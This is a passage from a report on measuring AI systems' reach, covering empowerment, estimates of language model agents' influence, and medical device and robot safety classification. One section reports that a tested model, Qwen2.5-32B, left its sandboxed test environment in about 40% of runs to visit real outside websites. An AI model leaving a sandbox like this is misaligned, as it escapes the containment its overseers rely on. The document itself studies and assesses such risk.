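A is the action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first H is an observer's uncertainty about the result before seeing which action the agent chose, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information I, which measures how much the choice of action determines the result. "Max" means the highest value of I across every way of distributing the choices among the available actions.

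Suppose the pump controller can send eight commands, and each produces a different flow rate. If it chooses each command equally often, an observer who has not seen the command has 3 bits of uncertainty about the flow rate, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Seeing the command removes all of that uncertainty, so the empowerment is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. When every action has a fixed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes. Extra commands that lead to the same state do not increase it. If a worn motor ran at one speed for the four lowest commands, only five flow rates would remain, and the empowerment would fall to about 2.3 bits.

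If the controller can read the flow rate but not change it, knowing what the controller did doesn't help predict the rate, so the two entropies are equal and the empowerment is 0 bits. This holds however much the controller can see. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) includes a proof in which an agent observes a hidden variable perfectly but has no empowerment, because its actions have no effect.

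Finally, suppose the controller can send all eight commands but only ever uses two. The information that passes from its actions to the flow rate is at most 1 bit, which it reaches only if the controller uses both commands equally often. If the controller chooses one of them nine times out of ten, the figure is about 0.47 bits.

The 3 bits depend only on the pump and its connection, so they would be the same for any model. The 1 bit also depends on the controller. It may be unable to format the other six commands correctly, or it may be able to send all eight but have had patients who needed only two of the rates.

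### What an agent could do and what it does

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call these two quantities potential and effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the maximum, which they treat as a property of the agent's situation. Effective empowerment is the amount that a particular way of behaving achieves, so it also depends on the agent's policy. Reach resembles potential empowerment. Jung and colleagues similarly say that their calculation considers only an agent's embodiment, meaning how its actions connect to its surroundings, and leaves its controller undefined.

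They show why the maximum matters with an example of an agent that has 100 actions. Ninety-nine lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose at random, it would nearly always end up in the first state, and the mutual information between its actions and the resulting states would be only about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all ways of choosing actions. Here it is 1 bit, reached when the agent chooses the odd action as often as the other ninety-nine together. This is the right answer for a risk assessor, because an email assistant may have a hundred harmless functions and one that deletes the mailbox, and the deletion is within its reach even if it hardly ever happens.

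Potential empowerment also depends on where the agent is. Jung and colleagues compute it for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, looking three moves ahead. It is generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, where walls block some moves. It is also higher near a waiting passenger, because the taxi can do something there that it can't do elsewhere. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as a generalisation of "mobility", a term from puzzles and games for the number of options open to a player. Mobility in the sense of travelling between places or systems would appear in the calculation as more reachable states.

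To keep skill out of the result, an assessor must first choose carefully whose view of the world to use. Empowerment traditionally counts only effects that the agent's own sensors can detect, so an email assistant that never sees what happens after it sends a message would score nothing for the consequences. If the calculation also relies on the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, knowledge raises the score. In a small worked example in *Active Inference* (2026), an agent's empowerment is 1 bit until it visits a cue that resolves its uncertainty about its surroundings, and higher afterwards. To measure reach, the assessor would have to use the actions' real effects, recorded from outside the agent.

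The second choice is how finely to divide the outcomes. A pump with eight settings has 3 bits of empowerment. If the same pump accepts 800 smaller steps over the same range, it has about 9.6 bits but is hardly more dangerous. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore requires anyone who compares systems to report the resolution and keep it fixed. The footnote by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel puts empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, divided roughly into thirds for constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact. Empowerment in bits can exceed 1, so an assessor would first have to divide it by some maximum. If that maximum is the value the agent would have if each of its actions had a different result, a switch that can only turn a lamp on and off would score 1, because its two actions have different results.

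Even with these choices settled, the calculation is practical only for small systems. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts by giving every action the same probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of actions with distinctive results until the total stops changing. It requires knowing what every sequence of actions leads to. Crafter, a survival game in which Ji and colleagues test their agents, has 17 actions, so there are about two trillion possible sequences of ten moves, and there are far more in a web browser.

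Ji and colleagues train an agent to perform as many distinguishable skills as it can from a given state, and use the result to estimate potential empowerment. They point out that this gives a lower bound, because the agent may not have found every option. A better learner would find more options in the same game and so get a higher estimate, which means the measure still depends on the agent's skill.

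### Estimating empowerment from an agent's records

The most direct attempt to apply empowerment to language model agents comes from Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They wanted a way to evaluate agents without writing a separate test for every goal, and they measure effective empowerment:

E(π) = average over visited states of I(a; s\* | s)

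Here π is the agent's policy, a is its action in state s, and s\* is a state the agent reaches a random number of steps later. The estimator, EELMA, works from text records of what an agent saw and did. A language model first converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. Two small neural networks then learn to match each later observation to its record. EELMA does this matching once with the agent's action and once without it. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to identify, the action had a large influence.

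An expert that always did the same thing in the same situation would score zero on this formula, because an observer who knew the situation could always predict its action. Song and colleagues give the agents many different goals, which makes their actions vary, but they do not give the estimator those goals.

They first checked EELMA on two text games that are small enough to calculate directly. In one, an agent moves around a grid with boxes in the way, and in the other it solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. The estimates ranked the states much as the direct calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

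The games also show how much effective empowerment depends on skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agent's score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, even though it had the same moves available and so the same reach. In another test, they added boxes or disks and compared effective empowerment with the theoretical maximum from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As the games became more complex, the agents achieved less of the maximum and earned lower rewards. The maximum is a property of the game, and much of the shortfall comes from how the agent plays.

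Song and colleagues next tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites in a sandbox. In three of its four domains (GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages of a shop), estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with the reward that the models earned. This is good evidence that effective empowerment tracks skill when the setting is fixed, as Song and colleagues hoped. It is also why the measure fails the test of swapping the pump's model. Even as a test of skill, the evidence is limited, because each domain compares only four models, and the three from OpenAI completed at most about 17% of the tasks in any domain. When Song and colleagues pooled all the domains, the correlation fell to 0.39, although the best of the simpler measures they tried reached only 0.16.

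### Logging in and wandering off

One experiment by Song and colleagues comes closer to measuring reach. WebArena normally logs agents in automatically. They switched this off for the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find a page with the username and password and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

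Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. Mutual information cannot be negative, but EELMA only approximates it, so its estimate can fall below zero when the true value is small. Most of the evidence comes from passwords. For usernames alone, the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because a valid username is no use without the password, and because the agent seldom typed an invalid username.

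EELMA had no list of important actions and no reward for logging in, yet it identified the moment when the agent gained access to much more of the site. A monitor that did this reliably could help detect movement between systems, including by routes that nobody had thought to list. Song and colleagues present the experiment as a case study in power-seeking, but the agents needed the login to do their assigned work, and the paper's general instructions for WebArena agents include the address of the password page. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether agents look for access they do not need.

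Song and colleagues also report three cases in which empowerment did not track success, with different implications for measuring reach. In WebArena's Shopping domain, models with higher empowerment did not earn more reward. The agents could already reach the right pages but may have lacked the skill to reason about the prices there.

On the Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment but poor results. In about 40% of its runs, it left the sandbox and visited outside websites, including the real Reddit. The empowerment score was misleading about the agent's ability but did reflect its reach, since it could get to parts of the internet that had nothing to do with the test.

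The last case comes from τ-bench, a customer service test in which agents use structured tools. In its airline domain, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. In the retail domain, where all three models passed only 3–7% of the tasks, empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller models invented tool calls, and each invalid call produced a different error message. EELMA counted the variety of messages as influence, although an invalid call would not have changed a customer's order. EELMA failed here as a measure of reach as well as of skill because it treated everything on the agent's screen as an outcome.

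### Why bits are not stakes

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, regardless of what they are, so many harmless options can outscore a single dangerous one. A controller that can set the pump's screen to any of 1,024 colours has 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only switch between a safe dose and a fatal one has 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They imagine a robot that chooses between two interfaces for a person who has one of four goals and three moves to reach it. The first interface is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each move the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which gives eight options per move and 9 bits over three moves. The second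 interface lets the person reach any of the four goals. Since the person can reach one of four goals at one of three moves, or never reach any, there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless board. Adding switches or moves can make the board's advantage arbitrarily large.

Empowerment has been used to study the power that people keep when AI systems assist them, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI system's own reach. It doesn't capture distribution reach, because the formula doesn't include the number of patients affected. If one command sets ten thousand pumps to the same rate, and there are eight possible rates, then there are eight possible results and the empowerment is 3 bits, the same as for a single pump.

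Empowerment therefore does not indicate how high the stakes are, except when it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the influence an agent's behaviour actually has, measured in bits, cannot exceed its potential empowerment. If the potential is 0 bits, no amount of skill will let the agent affect the outcomes that the calculation covers. No capability test can give a guarantee this strong, but it applies only to those outcomes. A read-only controller with no influence over the flow rate may still have plenty of influence over the nurse who reads its reports. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture this kind of indirect influence on what others believe and decide.

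An assessor can reduce the problem by choosing which outcomes to count. In the game Crafter, Ji and colleagues count only what the agent is carrying. If they had included its health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself ill. They had to judge for themselves what matters in the game, because the formula doesn't determine which outcomes to count.

Another option is to start from a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure combines the probabilities that a person would achieve each goal on the list if they tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this measure with empowerment. The two can produce different rankings even when every outcome is somebody's goal. In 50,000 randomly generated situations, the correlation between rankings by empowerment and rankings by a score derived from the goal-based measure averaged only 0.58.

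For risk assessment, the list could contain harms instead of goals, such as a fatal overdose or a leaked patient record. But a system's chance of causing each harm if it tried depends on its skill, so this version measures something close to the contextual capability described earlier. To leave skill out, the assessor would have to ask whether any sequence of actions that the system's connections allow leads to the harm.

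### Adding severity, reversibility and speed

Some information about an agent's reach is available from its list of tools before anyone runs it. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) grades the actions of compromised agents on a seven-level scale. L0 is no harm, and L1 is an attempt that a control blocked. A completed action that affects only the agent's own user is L2 if it is reversible and L3 if not. L4 is an action that reaches another person or shared data, L5 is one that gives somebody new access, and L6 is a chain of harmful actions that become more severe.

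To apply the scale, Owiredu-Ashley records the effects of 24 tools in a simulated office. Fourteen only read data and stay at L0, and ten can change something. These records would pass the test of swapping the model because they don't depend on which model uses the tools, but they do vary with the surroundings. Deleting a file is irreversible in this office because its storage has no restore function, and the level of an email depends on who receives it.

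The scale suits office software better than a drug pump because it records what kind of effect an action has but not how bad the effect is. A patient is another person, so a fatal overdose would be L4, the same as an unwanted calendar invitation to somebody outside the company. Severity needs a separate estimate, which for a physical system depends on details such as the drug or the robot's weight that a list of software tools doesn't contain.

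Adding up severity across tools has the same problem as counting them, because many harmless tools can outscore one dangerous tool. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives each of an agent's tools a weight, from 0.5 for read-only tools to 5.0 for tools that make irreversible changes. With a simple sum, thirty read-only tools would score 15 and one irreversible tool would score 5, so a harmless program that indexes documents would look three times as risky as one that can wipe a database. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the total for this reason, and prove that under their full scoring rule the number of tools alone cannot move an agent into a higher risk tier. A simpler solution for reach is to report the worst single outcome alongside any total.

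Neither of these tool-based ratings accounts for speed. Empowerment can, because it is calculated over a fixed number of steps. Jung and colleagues chose three steps for the taxi, but an assessor could choose the time a person needs to notice a problem and step in. If a nurse usually takes five minutes to answer an alarm, the relevant outcomes are those the pump can bring about in five minutes. The pump's reach would then depend on staffing as well as on the machine, so the same pump could have a greater reach at night, when one nurse covers the whole ward.

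## How do medical device rules weigh contact with the body?

In 1957 the American microbiologist Earle Spaulding proposed deciding how thoroughly hospitals should disinfect reusable equipment based mainly on which part of the body it touches. Later rules for medical devices also take account of how long contact lasts, what energy or drug a device delivers and, for software, what harm a wrong decision could cause. Physical reach is therefore a formal factor in these rules. Skill plays almost no part when a device gets its class, although autonomy sometimes does.

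### Schemes based on contact alone

Spaulding's classification has three categories. Critical equipment, such as a surgical instrument, enters sterile tissue or the blood vessels, so staff must sterilise it. Semicritical equipment, such as some endoscopes, touches mucous membranes or broken skin and needs at least high-level disinfection. Noncritical equipment, such as a blood-pressure cuff, touches only intact skin and generally needs cleaning and low-level disinfection. Two instruments that look alike can belong to different categories if doctors use them on different parts of the body.

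The international standards known as ISO 10993, which help manufacturers judge whether a device's materials could harm the body, classify devices by where they touch the body and for how long. Contact is limited if it lasts up to 24 hours, prolonged up to 30 days, and permanent after that. A table based on the 2009 edition, with additions from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the biological effects to consider for each combination of site and time. A device that sits on intact skin for a few hours has three: damage to cells, allergic sensitisation and irritation. An implant that stays in the blood for more than 30 days has eleven, including cancer.

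Both schemes pass the test of swapping the pump's model, since neither depends on the software. They can ignore software because the harms they cover, infection and toxicity from materials, happen through contact. A wrong dose can also reach a patient without contact between the patient and the device, through a doctor who believes a number on a screen. Spaulding's noncritical category includes both computers and bedpans, so a computer that runs a dosing program is classified the same way as a bedpan.

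Contact is an imperfect guide even to infection risk. Flexible endoscopes have narrow channels that hold contamination, and investigators have linked some endoscopes to outbreaks of resistant bacteria without finding an obvious breach of the cleaning procedure.

### Site, duration and energy in the EU rules

The main EU law on medical devices is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Its Annex VIII contains 22 rules that sort devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. According to the European Commission's *Medical device classification*, the manufacturer applies these rules based on the device's intended purpose. Most manufacturers of class I devices can declare compliance themselves, but devices in higher classes must be assessed by an independent organisation, called a notified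 body, before they go on sale. The class also helps determine which duties the EU AI Act places on a device that contains AI.

*Guidance on classification of medical devices*, from the MDCG, a committee of national authorities, lists criteria that include the duration of contact, the degree of invasiveness, the part of the body and whether the device depends on a source of energy. The annex defines three bands of continuous use: transient (under 60 minutes), short-term (60 minutes to 30 days) and long-term (over 30 days). A urinary catheter, for example, enters through a natural opening. If it doesn't connect to a powered device, Rule 5 puts it in class I for transient use, IIa for short-term use and IIb for long-term use. A manufacturer can't avoid the longer bands by telling users to replace each catheter immediately with another of the same type, because the periods add up.

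Where a device touches the body can matter more than how long it stays there. A surgically invasive device made specifically to touch the heart, brain or spinal cord is in class III even if the contact lasts only a minute. But reusable surgical instruments such as scalpels are normally in class I, although they cut into the body.

Separate rules cover active devices, which the regulation defines as depending on a source of energy other than the human body (McCarthy, *Using the Classification rules in Annex VIII*). Rule 12 puts active devices that deliver drugs in class IIa, or in IIb if the delivery is potentially hazardous given the substance, the part of the body and the method. Two pumps with the same motor and speed range could therefore belong to different classes because one delivers a more dangerous drug. Rule 9 applies much the same approach to devices that deliver energy.

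Rule 19, which covers nanomaterials, comes closest to grading reach directly. It puts a device that contains them in class IIa if the potential for exposure inside the body is negligible, class IIb if it is low, and class III if it is medium or high.

If several rules apply to one device, the strictest one determines its class. This avoids the problem that arose with adding up scores for software tools, because harmless features can't offset direct contact with the heart. The class also doesn't depend on how well the device does its job, which the manufacturer has to show separately with clinical evidence. A better dosing algorithm with the same intended purpose stays in the same class.

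### How Rules 11 and 22 treat software

Software doesn't touch anyone, so the annex classifies it differently. Software that drives a device or influences its use takes that device's class. Software that is independent of any device is classified on its own, usually under Rule 11, based on how people use the information it provides. If they use it to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the software is in class IIa, or in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, or in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

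Rule 11 therefore counts the kind of indirect influence that the empowerment measures leave out. A program that only shows a number to a nurse can be in the highest class if acting on the number could kill someone. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the current wording leaves virtually no medical device software in class I, the lowest class.

Rule 22 puts active therapeutic devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. A closed-loop system measures something in the patient, such as blood sugar, and adjusts the treatment by itself. An automated defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and determines whether to allow a shock. Its pads touch only skin, and a manual defibrillator delivers a similar shock. The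 automated one is in class III because it makes the diagnosis, so in this report's terms Rule 22 is mostly about autonomy.

### The IMDRF matrix and the proposed amendments

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a different scheme in 2014. It covers software that has a medical purpose and isn't part of a hardware device. Its categories run from I to IV, with IV the highest.

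| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The rows show severity, and the columns show how directly the software's output leads to action. Software "treats" if someone or something will act on its output immediately or soon, for instance through a connected device. It "drives" if it guides the next step and "informs" if it only adds to what the clinician knows. The columns therefore mix autonomy with reach, because software can move toward "treats" either when a person stops checking its output or when an engineer connects it to a machine.

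An IMDRF document from January 2025, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, also covers software built into devices. It asks manufacturers to describe the intended use, users, setting, inputs and outputs, and the output's role in clinical work. The list separates facts that the 2014 matrix merges, but the document offers no new matrix and leaves each regulator to decide how much each fact counts.

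The EU is now trying to bring Rule 11 closer to the matrix. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the MDR. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the proposal would put some software, reusable surgical instruments and accessories to active implants in lower classes. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Commission official Al Khayat said the aim is to follow the IMDRF categories and avoid high classes for software that has limited impact on patients, but called it "very complicated" to turn a matrix into words.

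The trade association COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* also objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" in the proposed text are too open to interpretation. Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above. Both readings could be right if most of the affected software moves from class IIb to IIa, because it would then be in a lower class but its manufacturers would still need a notified body.

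The Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal, as reported in RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Until the change becomes law, the existing Rule 11 applies.

### Device classes in the United States

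The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices pose moderate risk and may also need special controls for their type, such as particular tests. Class III devices pose high risk and generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route to market.

The FDA assigns each type of device to a class, so a manufacturer doesn't work through a list of rules about contact. Most new class II devices reach the market by showing "substantial equivalence" to one already on sale (the 510(k) route). If there is no suitable earlier device, a manufacturer can ask for a new classification through the De Novo route. How a device is regulated therefore depends on precedent as well as on contact with the body, which affects how much harm that type of device can do.

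### One dosing algorithm in three forms

Suppose a company develops an algorithm to calculate doses of a drug that is lethal in overdose. It sells the algorithm as advice to a clinician, as a controller for an external pump, and as a controller for an implanted pump. The table lists two versions of the external pump because the EU treats them differently.

| Form | EU class under the current rules | US treatment |
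|---|---|---|
| Advice to a clinician | III on a literal reading of Rule 11 | Sometimes not a device at all |
| External pump, nurse confirms each dose | Probably IIb | Usually class II |
| External pump, closed loop | III | Class II for one main type of insulin controller |
| Implanted pump | III | Class III |

Software that advises a clinician has no contact with the patient, yet it can have a higher EU class than the algorithm that runs a pump. Rule 11 puts software in class III if a decision based on its information could cause death, and here it could. The pump's software takes the class of the pump, which is IIb under Rule 12 if the delivery is potentially hazardous. The difference may be smaller in practice, because EU guidance from 2019 links Rule 11 to the IMDRF matrix, which could put the advisory software in class IIb since a clinician still makes the decision. If the pump's software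 also displays recommendations, Rule 11 could apply to it too, because the strictest applicable rule determines the class.

In the United States, software that gives dosing advice may fall outside the legal definition of a device if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An algorithm that nobody can follow is therefore more likely to need the FDA's permission than a simple formula, even if it is more accurate.

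The third row differs from the second in autonomy but not in physical reach. The pump has the same needle, drug and range of flow rates, but a sensor has replaced the nurse's confirmation. The EU moves the system to class III for this reason. In 2019 the FDA authorised Control-IQ, software that automatically adjusts insulin delivery, through the De Novo route and created a class II category with special controls for controllers of its kind. The EU therefore puts much the same combination of reach and autonomy in a stricter class than the FDA does.

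Under EU rules, the implant is in class III no matter who makes the decision. Rule 8 puts active implants in that class, and Rule 9 does the same for active devices that control, monitor or directly influence them. The algorithm could therefore be in class III even if it ran on a bedside unit that never touches the patient, and so could software that only reads the implant's data.

### Internet connection and external safeguards

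Two other rules address reach more directly. The first, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has applied since March 2023. It defines a "cyber device" as one that includes software, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The manufacturer must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, provide updates, and give the FDA a list of the software components.

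The FDA's guidance interprets the "ability" to connect to the internet broadly enough to cover a device with a USB port that could link it, even if the manufacturer never intended that use. Two pumps with identical dosing software can therefore be subject to different legal requirements because only one has a network port. But the definition of a cyber device does not account for the extent of the connection, so it covers both a pump that sends a daily battery reading and one that accepts dose commands from anywhere in the world.

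The definition is also mainly about who can reach the device, whereas an AI system's network reach is what the system itself can reach. The two often go together, since the same port can carry an attacker's command in and the pump's messages out. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that the EU proposal would also add cybersecurity to the safety requirements for medical devices. The proposal would add duties to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities as well.

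The second rule comes from IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical device software. It has three safety classes, which determine how rigorous the development process must be:

- **Class A** is for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or whose contribution leaves no unacceptable risk once safeguards outside the software are in place.
- **Class B** is for software that leaves an unacceptable risk of non-serious injury after those safeguards.
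- **Class C** is for software that leaves an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury after them.

To assign the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so it can't argue for class A by showing that its algorithm is right 99.99% of the time. But it can add a mechanical valve that physically prevents the pump from exceeding a safe rate. If the valve leaves no unacceptable risk, the dosing software could fall from class C to class A with no change to its code. The manufacturer would also have to consider doses that are too low, which the valve doesn't prevent.

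This separates reach from capability more clearly than any of the other device rules. It treats the software's skill as unknown and focuses on the worst the software could do, much as Stix and colleagues recommend for advanced AI. The separation is incomplete because a safeguard outside the software can reduce autonomy instead of reach, as when a second nurse checks every dose.

### Autonomy levels in surgical robots

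*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) screened 37,981 records in FDA databases, identified 49 surgical robots, and rated each on a five-level scale.

| Level | Division of work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2. Task autonomy | The robot performs preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 (8%) |
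| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot also generates a plan for the particular patient | 3 (6%) |
| 4 and 5. Higher autonomy | The robot makes more of the decisions independently | 0 |

The three robots at autonomy level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take samples from the prostate and remove hair follicles for transplants. They share a rating, but a mistake in the hip or prostate could do much more damage than one in the scalp. The da Vinci system, at level 1, makes no movements of its own, but it holds instruments deep inside the body. Lee and colleagues accept that autonomy levels are an incomplete guide to risk, which they call "ultimately procedure-specific".

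The FDA put all 49 robots in the review by Lee and colleagues in class II, whatever their autonomy or the part of the body they treat. Lee and colleagues set out to study class II robots, so the shared class is not strong evidence that autonomy and body part have no effect on classification. They searched the 510(k) and De Novo databases and a register of device identifiers, but not the database of premarket approvals, where class III devices normally appear. They attribute the shared class largely to precedent. AESOP, the first robot that the FDA cleared, entered class II in 1993, and later manufacturers could compare their robots with earlier ones. They also warn of "predicate creep", in which each device is judged equivalent to the one before it, but small changes add up to a device very different from the first.

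Autonomy didn't affect the robots' class, but it may have affected whether they had clinical test data. All three level 3 robots had such data, as did three of the four at level 2 but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. With so few robots at the higher levels, the pattern is only suggestive. The surgeon's role probably also helps explain the moderate class, since a surgeon has to approve the robot's plan or action at levels 2 and 3. Some observers expect the FDA to put future level 4 and 5 robots in class III.

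The levels are open to dispute. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, rates robotic bone milling at level 4, where Lee and colleagues gave one such robot level 3. It also gives level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the laser carries out a programmed sequence after the surgeon sets it up. The FDA regulates the lasers that reshape the cornea as class III devices, so they were unlikely to appear in the 2024 review. An older technical report on medical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, divides autonomy into four functions instead of giving it a single number. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, these are generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The bone-milling robot generates the plan and executes it, while the surgeon selects and monitors. This describes the robot more fully than level 3 or level 4 does, but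 it still doesn't specify which bone the robot is cutting.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes narrow limits on its use. The system treats only adults whose acne is not severe, prescribes only drugs applied to the skin, and chooses from treatment pathways approved in advance.

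Physician review becomes looser in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports from the company's own account. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. (ASCO AI in Oncology gives different details, including a single physician in the first stage and weekly sampling in the third.)

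To move to the next stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and must get written approval from the state. A good test result can give the system more autonomy but no new drugs, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its proposal unless all parties sign an amendment. Regulators rarely relax limits on a system's autonomy while keeping its scope fixed, as this pilot does.

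However, only the reach of each individual prescription stays fixed. The number of patients grows from 100 to 500 and beyond, so distribution reach rises together with autonomy. The first stage is also too small to rule out uncommon harms. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That uncertainty is tolerable because the acne is mild and the drugs are topical.

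An earlier Utah pilot, by the company Doctronic, has much wider reach in one respect, because its AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, for conditions from asthma to hypertension. It may not renew controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Good results with asthma drugs therefore don't relax the review of blood-pressure drugs. Utah separates reach from autonomy, but sets the AI's autonomy anew for each class of drug added to its reach.

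The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) nevertheless urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that nobody had consulted it, and that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years. A short drug list limits the harm from a wrong prescription but does little to limit the harm from an unnoticed disease. That objection applies less to Nolla's pilot, where the condition is mild, but a mistaken diagnosis could still delay the right treatment.

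The state's agreements set these limits, which do not depend on a device class. According to Dinsmore, the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot because it considered the issue outside its purview. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device under federal law, which a state cannot waive.

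### What "intended purpose" combines

EU classification depends on a device's intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. For a pump, this statement might give the drug, the route into the body and the maximum duration, which all concern reach. It might also specify that a nurse confirms each dose, which concerns autonomy. Annex VIII applies separate rules to these facts, such as Rule 12 for the drug and Rule 22 for closed-loop control. But the strictest applicable rule sets the device's single class, so an assessor who knows only that a device is in class III can't tell whether it touches the heart or makes its own treatment decisions.

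The combination also gives manufacturers some control over a device's class. A company could change the stated purpose of its dosing software from setting the dose to suggesting one for a nurse to confirm. The system would no longer be closed-loop and might move from class III to IIb, even with the same algorithm and pump. The lower class reflects a reduction in risk if nurses check each suggestion carefully, but if a busy nurse confirms every dose without reading it, the system has almost as much autonomy as before under less strict rules.

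Rules based on intended purpose can also miss a product's actual reach. The section 524B definition depends partly on what a device is able to connect to, but the EU rules and the definition of a medical device itself depend mainly on what the manufacturer intends. A general-purpose chat window usually has no device class, because its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment. This is true even if a million people ask it how much of a drug to take, while a specialised dosing calculator with a few hundred users may need assessment by a notified body.

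## How do robot safety rules weigh space, speed and force?

Compared with medical device rules, robot safety rules depend less on what a manufacturer says a product is for and more on how far and how fast a robot can move, how hard it can press and how close people come to it. The skill of the robot's control program hardly affects the calculations. Engineers developed these rules for machines that repeat fixed movements, often inside a cage. A robot that runs on a language model can do harm without moving fast or pressing hard, and recent tests suggest this is a practical problem.

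### Severity, exposure and avoidance

Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether someone could avoid or limit the harm. A designer first sets out the machine's limits, including its intended use, foreseeable misuse and the space it needs, then looks for hazards and estimates each risk. To reduce a risk, the designer must first try to change the machine itself, for example by making an arm lighter, then add guards such as fences, and only then rely on warnings such as signs.

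Another standard, ISO 13849-1, uses a simpler estimate to decide how reliable a machine's safety functions must be. A safety function is a part of the control system that protects people, such as a circuit that stops a robot when someone opens a gate. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* lists three choices the designer makes. The injury is either slight (normally reversible) or serious (normally irreversible or fatal). Exposure to the hazard is either rare or brief, or else frequent or long. Avoiding the harm is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible. Together, these choices determine the required performance level, from a to e.

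| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

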